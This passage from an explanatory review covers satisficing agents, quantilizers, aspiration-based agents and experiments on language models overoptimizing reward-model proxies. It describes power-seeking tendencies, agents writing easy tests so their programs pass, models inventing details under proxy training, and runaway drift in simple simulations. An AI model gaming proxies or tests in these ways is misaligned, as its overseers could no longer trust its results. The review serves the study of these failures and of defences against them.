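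A satisficing agent with a threshold of 3 picks at random between the outcomes worth 10 and 5. In the two orders where death is worth 0, it always survives. In the other four, death is one of the two acceptable outcomes, so the agent survives half the time. Survival is therefore at least as likely as death in every order. Across all six orders, the agent survives two-thirds of the time on average, as often as the maximizing agent.

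The general result for satisficing has these conditions:

- The agent chooses from a finite set of options, with equal chances for all those whose expected utility reaches a fixed threshold.
- The larger group of options contains *n* copies of the smaller group. For each copy, swapping certain outcomes turns the smaller group into that copy, without disturbing the other copies or changing the full set of options.

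Whatever utilities the outcomes start with, at least *n* times as many rearrangements of those utilities then favor the larger group as favor the smaller one. In the Pac-Man example, *n* is 2.

The theorem doesn't give the probability that a real satisficing agent will seek power, because it counts rearrangements of utilities, and designers don't choose a goal by shuffling utilities. The tendency also doesn't require a drive for power, since an agent that picks one of the three Pac-Man outcomes at random would survive two-thirds of the time too. Reaching a randomly chosen outcome still takes competence. Turner and Tadepalli compare it to driving to a random destination, which is very different from turning the steering wheel at random.

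They also list cases in which the result is no cause for concern, such as an agent whose goals match human interests, or doesn't apply, such as an agent whose choices can't be redirected by changing its goal. The theorem still refutes the idea that replacing maximization with a threshold is enough to remove the tendency.

### Quantilizers and their bound

The quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2016, is an agent designed to stay close to ordinary behavior. It starts with a set of ordinary actions, such as those people might take, weighted by how likely people are to take them. It then ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping the same relative weights. With *q* = 0.1, it picks from the top 10%.

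Discarding the lower-ranked actions makes each remaining action more likely, by a factor of at most 1/*q*. Expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times the expected harm of picking an ordinary action at random. This limit holds even if the designers don't know which actions are harmful.

Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely actions. One games the proxy, ranks first and does 1,000 units of harm, and the rest do no harm.

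| Decision rule | Actions it may pick | Chance of the harmful action | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.01 | 100 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| Maximizing agent | 1 | certain | 1,000 |

With *q* = 0.01, the expected harm is 100 times that of random choice, which is the most the bound allows, and a hundredth of the maximizing agent's. A satisficing agent that picked at random from the same 100 actions would do equally well, but its designers have to set a utility threshold instead of a fraction. If gaming the proxy scores far above every other action and they set the threshold in that gap, only the harmful action meets it.

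The bound assumes that the proxy leaves out only harms. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines proxies that may also leave out benefits. If half of the ordinary actions bring an unrecorded benefit of 1,000 and the other half an unrecorded harm of 1,000, ordinary behavior does no net harm on average. But if the harmful half ranks higher on the proxy, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 or less picks only harmful actions. Carey proved that when unrecorded benefits and harms have no limit, only plain imitation of ordinary actions has a guarantee.

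MIRI also acknowledged that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 faces the choice in the table 100 times, it has a 63% chance of taking the harmful action at least once, compared with 1% for random choice.

*Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where designers would find a set of actions they can trust, and how they would estimate its average error. It warns that lowering *q* may seem to improve performance until the agent suddenly fails. The choice of this set also affects power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli extend their theorem to quantilizers that start with every option equally likely. Their extension doesn't cover a set based on human behavior, which could make attempts to seize power rare because few people make them.

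### Lost performance and successors

Shah and colleagues object that limiting optimization restricts an agent's planning on every task, harmless or not. They expect a significant loss of performance and doubt that the benefits of satisficing agents or quantilizers will justify it. The loss could be large when people rarely think of the best solution. If only one ordinary action in a million is a brilliant and harmless plan, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 picks it, on average, at most once in 10,000 tries.

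A lower proxy score is not always a loss, because the highest-scoring action may be the one that games the proxy. Taylor also suggested requiring low impact only within a restricted domain, which would leave the agent freer elsewhere. Shah and colleagues stated an expectation rather than a measured result, and they noted that researchers had not tried most such designs on frontier systems.

The other main objection, from *Embedded Agency*, is that a quantilizer that improves itself or builds another agent has no special reason to make the result a quantilizer. MIRI had already answered a similar objection. Handing a task to a maximizing agent can be an effective way to satisfice, but a quantilizer is unlikely to do it if ordinary actions seldom include it. This reply depends on which actions count as ordinary. Software engineers routinely write programs that maximize something, so building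 a maximizing agent might be quite ordinary for a quantilizer based on their work.

### Aiming for a range

Dima and colleagues, including Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, drop the assumption that more is better. Their agent receives an "aspiration", a range of acceptable values for one or more expected totals. In one of their examples, the agent must buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each, and buying an eleventh would count as a failure.

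The agent first uses a model of its environment to work out which expected totals are still achievable after each action. It then picks a candidate action freely and, where necessary, mixes it with another whose expected total is on the other side of the target. If the target is 10 apples, and the candidate leads to 6 on average and the other action to 14, choosing each with probability ½ gives an expected total of 10. After each step, the agent adjusts its target for what it has already obtained.

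An average of 10 could come from results that are always either 6 or 14, so Dima and colleagues suggest favoring actions whose results vary little. They also suggest staying close to a default policy, perhaps one learned from people, and avoiding states from which the agent could make its surroundings very unpredictable. They advise against maximizing any of these criteria. Instead, the agent would choose partly at random, and would be more likely to choose actions that do better on them.

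An agent whose aspiration has only a lower limit starts out as a satisficing agent. But the range of totals it aims for can narrow from step to step until it excludes the highest ones, so the agent avoids maximizing in more situations than a satisficing agent would.

The method comes with a proof that the agent meets any achievable aspiration if the environment is finite, no state ever recurs, and the agent's model is accurate. The proof does not cover safety, which depends on the additional criteria. Dima and colleagues describe these criteria as heuristic, so the designers still have to work out which of the acceptable actions are safe.

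## Tests on AI systems: what happens when a target is pushed hard or held back

The formal arguments concern idealized agents that calculate expected utility and act on it. Most of the experiments use language models, the systems behind chatbots, which only roughly fit that description. Training can make a language model more likely to produce high-scoring outputs, but the model doesn't necessarily compare its options or work out their scores. The experiments also record only what the systems do, not anything like the regret or unhappiness measured in the research on people.

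### Pushing a proxy harder

Human ratings of a chatbot's answers are expensive, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and use its score as the proxy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens as a language model is optimized more and more strongly against such a proxy. To avoid paying for huge numbers of ratings, they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in place of human raters. They then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences.

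The researchers optimized against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger *n* means more optimization. In reinforcement learning, repeated training steps make high-scoring answers more likely. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score was still rising.

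For best-of-*n*, the gain in gold score closely followed the formula *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the answers have moved from those of the original model. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gain is 0.8 at *d* = 1, peaks at 1.25 at *d* = 2.5, and returns to zero at *d* = 5. Gao and his colleagues chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

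Gold scores were better when the proxy was larger or trained on more data. A larger language model gained less from the optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the original model.

The fall in the gold score matters more than the gap between the two scores. If the proxy were just the gold score plus ordinary random noise, optimization would raise the gold score less than the proxy score, as with the coach who picks players by height, but the gold score would keep rising. The fall therefore suggests a worse kind of error, in which answers get the highest proxy scores for the wrong reasons.

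Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern with a newer training method. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to answer medical questions, using a cheap model, GPT-4o mini, to grade each answer against a checklist. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded Qwen's answers to a separate set of questions. The score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o mini rose to 72%. On science questions, the score from Sonnet fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46% at step 600.

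A judge that is always too strict or too lenient by the same amount can't make the two scores move in opposite directions. The stronger judge is also a model, though, and could make its own mistakes as the answers change. Yang and colleagues also tried leaving out a random part of the checklist at each training step. When they left out about half, the fall on science questions shrank to 16.4 points, with no loss on the score used for training.

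*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar failure in a language model trained to search for information and cite sources. The model could earn reward for correct answers, but also for searching a lot, producing citations and using the right format. Between training steps 500 and 1,000, its reward rose, but the share of test questions it answered exactly right fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always make results worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. The proxy still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm.

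Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found a less dramatic result in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained small language models against two different proxies and used two larger reward models to measure true quality. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score did not reflect a gain in true quality, yet true quality leveled off instead of collapsing. They attribute this to a standard penalty for moving away from the original model. With a looser penalty, true quality fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 under tighter ones. Even the larger fall is small, and it comes from a single exploratory run. Gao and his colleagues had found that such a penalty works much like stopping the training early, which would explain why true quality leveled off even if the proxy was no better at measuring it.

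Stable average quality can also hide specific failures. After training against one of the proxies, Wang's models invented details in answer to 97% to 100% of questions about studies, laws and companies that don't exist, up from 83% and 95%. After training against the other, they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of data can support. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The highest true gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, doubling what 600 comparisons achieved would take 600<sup>4</sup>, or about 130 billion, comparisons. Their theory also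 implies that the KL divergence designers allow should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Designers with limited data therefore have a reason to stop optimizing early even if they care only about performance.

### Giving a language model a bounded target

In those experiments, a higher proxy score always counted as better. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models keep to a target when going past it counts as worse. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini through simple text simulations, with ten runs of 100 steps per model. At each step, the model received the current state, its latest rewards and the full history, and replied with one or two numbers.

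In one simulation, the model had to keep two independent quantities close to 100 while both changed at random. It could add to either quantity but not subtract, so when one was too high it had to wait. It earned a point for each unit it added, but once a quantity was more than 10 away from its target, it lost 10 points for every unit of the difference. Both models often did this well for a while and then pushed one quantity far beyond its target. In an extreme run, GPT-4o mini began increasing the amount it added at step 31, usually by five each time. By step 99 it was adding 325 units at once, and the quantity was almost 11,000 above its target.

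In another simulation, the model could divide up to ten units per step between two stockpiles, and each extra unit was worth less as a stockpile grew. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided the units fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it put all ten into the first stockpile. It finished with 1,076 units in one and 154 in the other.

The drift did not always occur. Both models mostly succeeded when they had only one quantity to keep near a target. In a simulation of harvesting a renewable resource, Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much, but GPT-4o mini took too little.

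Nobody has published an overall failure rate for these tests. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report that models failed the stockpile task often when the instructions didn't mention balance and occasionally when they did. Models rarely recovered once they had drifted, though some runs went well to the end. The researchers argue that averages would hide the pattern, because failures start at different times and affect different quantities. This justifies not averaging the runs, but the researchers could still have counted how many failed.

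The models were not maximizing their reward, despite the comparison with runaway optimizers. At step 99 of the extreme run, GPT-4o mini earned 325 points for the units it added and lost about 110,000 for the excess. In the stockpile run, Claude 3.5 Haiku earned about 0.9 points for its last ten units. It would have earned 6.3 by adding them to the neglected stockpile, even before counting the penalty for imbalance. A maximizing agent that understood the rewards would have changed its behavior in both cases.

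Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest, without making a firm claim, that the models may copy the pattern of their own recent answers, default to treating more as better, or have trouble keeping track of two goals. Long repetition may also disturb a model's internal state. Copying fits the steady increases of five especially well. The researchers included the history in every run, but the tasks don't require it, so they could test this explanation by leaving it out. Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

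### Restraint and its price

Shah and colleagues expected limits on optimization to reduce performance a lot, but few experiments have measured the reduction directly. An early test used simulated agents instead of language models. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt and colleagues studied environments where a few states show a false reward. Their "quantilising agent" first visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose displayed reward reaches a threshold, and stays there. Because it uses a threshold instead of a fixed fraction, it is closer to Turner and Tadepalli's satisficing agent than to Taylor's quantilizer.

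Suppose there are 1,000 states with rewards between 0 and 1, and one of them shows a false reward. If the displayed rewards are spread out enough, the best threshold is about 0.97, and at least 32 states reach it. The agent then has at most about a 3% chance of choosing the false state, and its expected true reward is at least 0.94. An agent that goes to the state with the highest displayed reward could get a true reward of 0.

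In 100 simulated runs, the quantilising agent collected about as much displayed reward as Q-learning, a standard method that tries to maximize reward, and much more true reward. Its results varied more between runs, however. Adding random actions to a maximizing agent would not give the same protection, because most of those actions might lead to the false state.

*MONA* (Farquhar et al., 2025) limits how far ahead an agent optimizes. If an agent writes the tests for a computer program and then the program itself, ordinary reinforcement learning can reward it for writing easy tests, because the program will then pass them. With MONA, the reward for each step ignores what the agent earns later. Instead, an overseer judges how useful the step seems for the rest of the task and adds that judgment to the immediate reward. The agent therefore gains nothing from a step that only sets up a later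 reward, unless the overseer approves of that step.

An agent trained with MONA can still exploit errors in the reward for a single step, which MONA's designers consider easier to fix. The agent's long-term planning also depends on the overseer's foresight, so it gets no reward for a good plan that the overseer doesn't recognize.

Training on short-term results without such foresight can make long-term results worse. In an experiment from *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026), researchers trained a language model to restock onions in a simulated business and scored each morning's decision separately. Those scores improved, but the value of the business over 90 days fell. The scores missed links between decisions, such as minimum orders that covered several products on the same truck and stock that spoiled days later. The experiment did not test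 MONA, whose overseer is supposed to take such effects into account. To remedy this, the researchers took the opposite approach to MONA's and scored the whole period, so that delayed losses counted.

Researchers have also tested thresholds on language models. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduces SITAlign, which steers a model as it writes to make its answers as helpful as possible while trying to keep their expected harmlessness score above a threshold. The researchers first scored answers for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 rated more than 90% of the answers that scored −12 or higher as harmless, so the researchers saw little need to push the score further.

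They compared SITAlign with a method that maximizes a weighted mix of helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 judged how often each method's answers were at least as good as a baseline model's. SITAlign's rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher, but the other method did better on harmlessness. The threshold therefore improved performance but reduced safety, the reverse of the tradeoff Shah and colleagues had in mind. Raising the threshold made the answers more harmless and less helpful, until the gain in harmlessness leveled off. GPT-4 also informed the choice of threshold, so any blind spot it has would affect both that choice and the judging of the results.

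SITAlign is only partly a satisficing method, because it still maximizes helpfulness, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Its designers left open whether thresholds reduce overoptimization. In an experiment like Gao's, a limit on the proxy score would prevent the gold score from falling only if the researchers set it no higher than the proxy score at which the gold score peaks. They could find that point because they had a gold model, but developers with only the proxy would have to guess.
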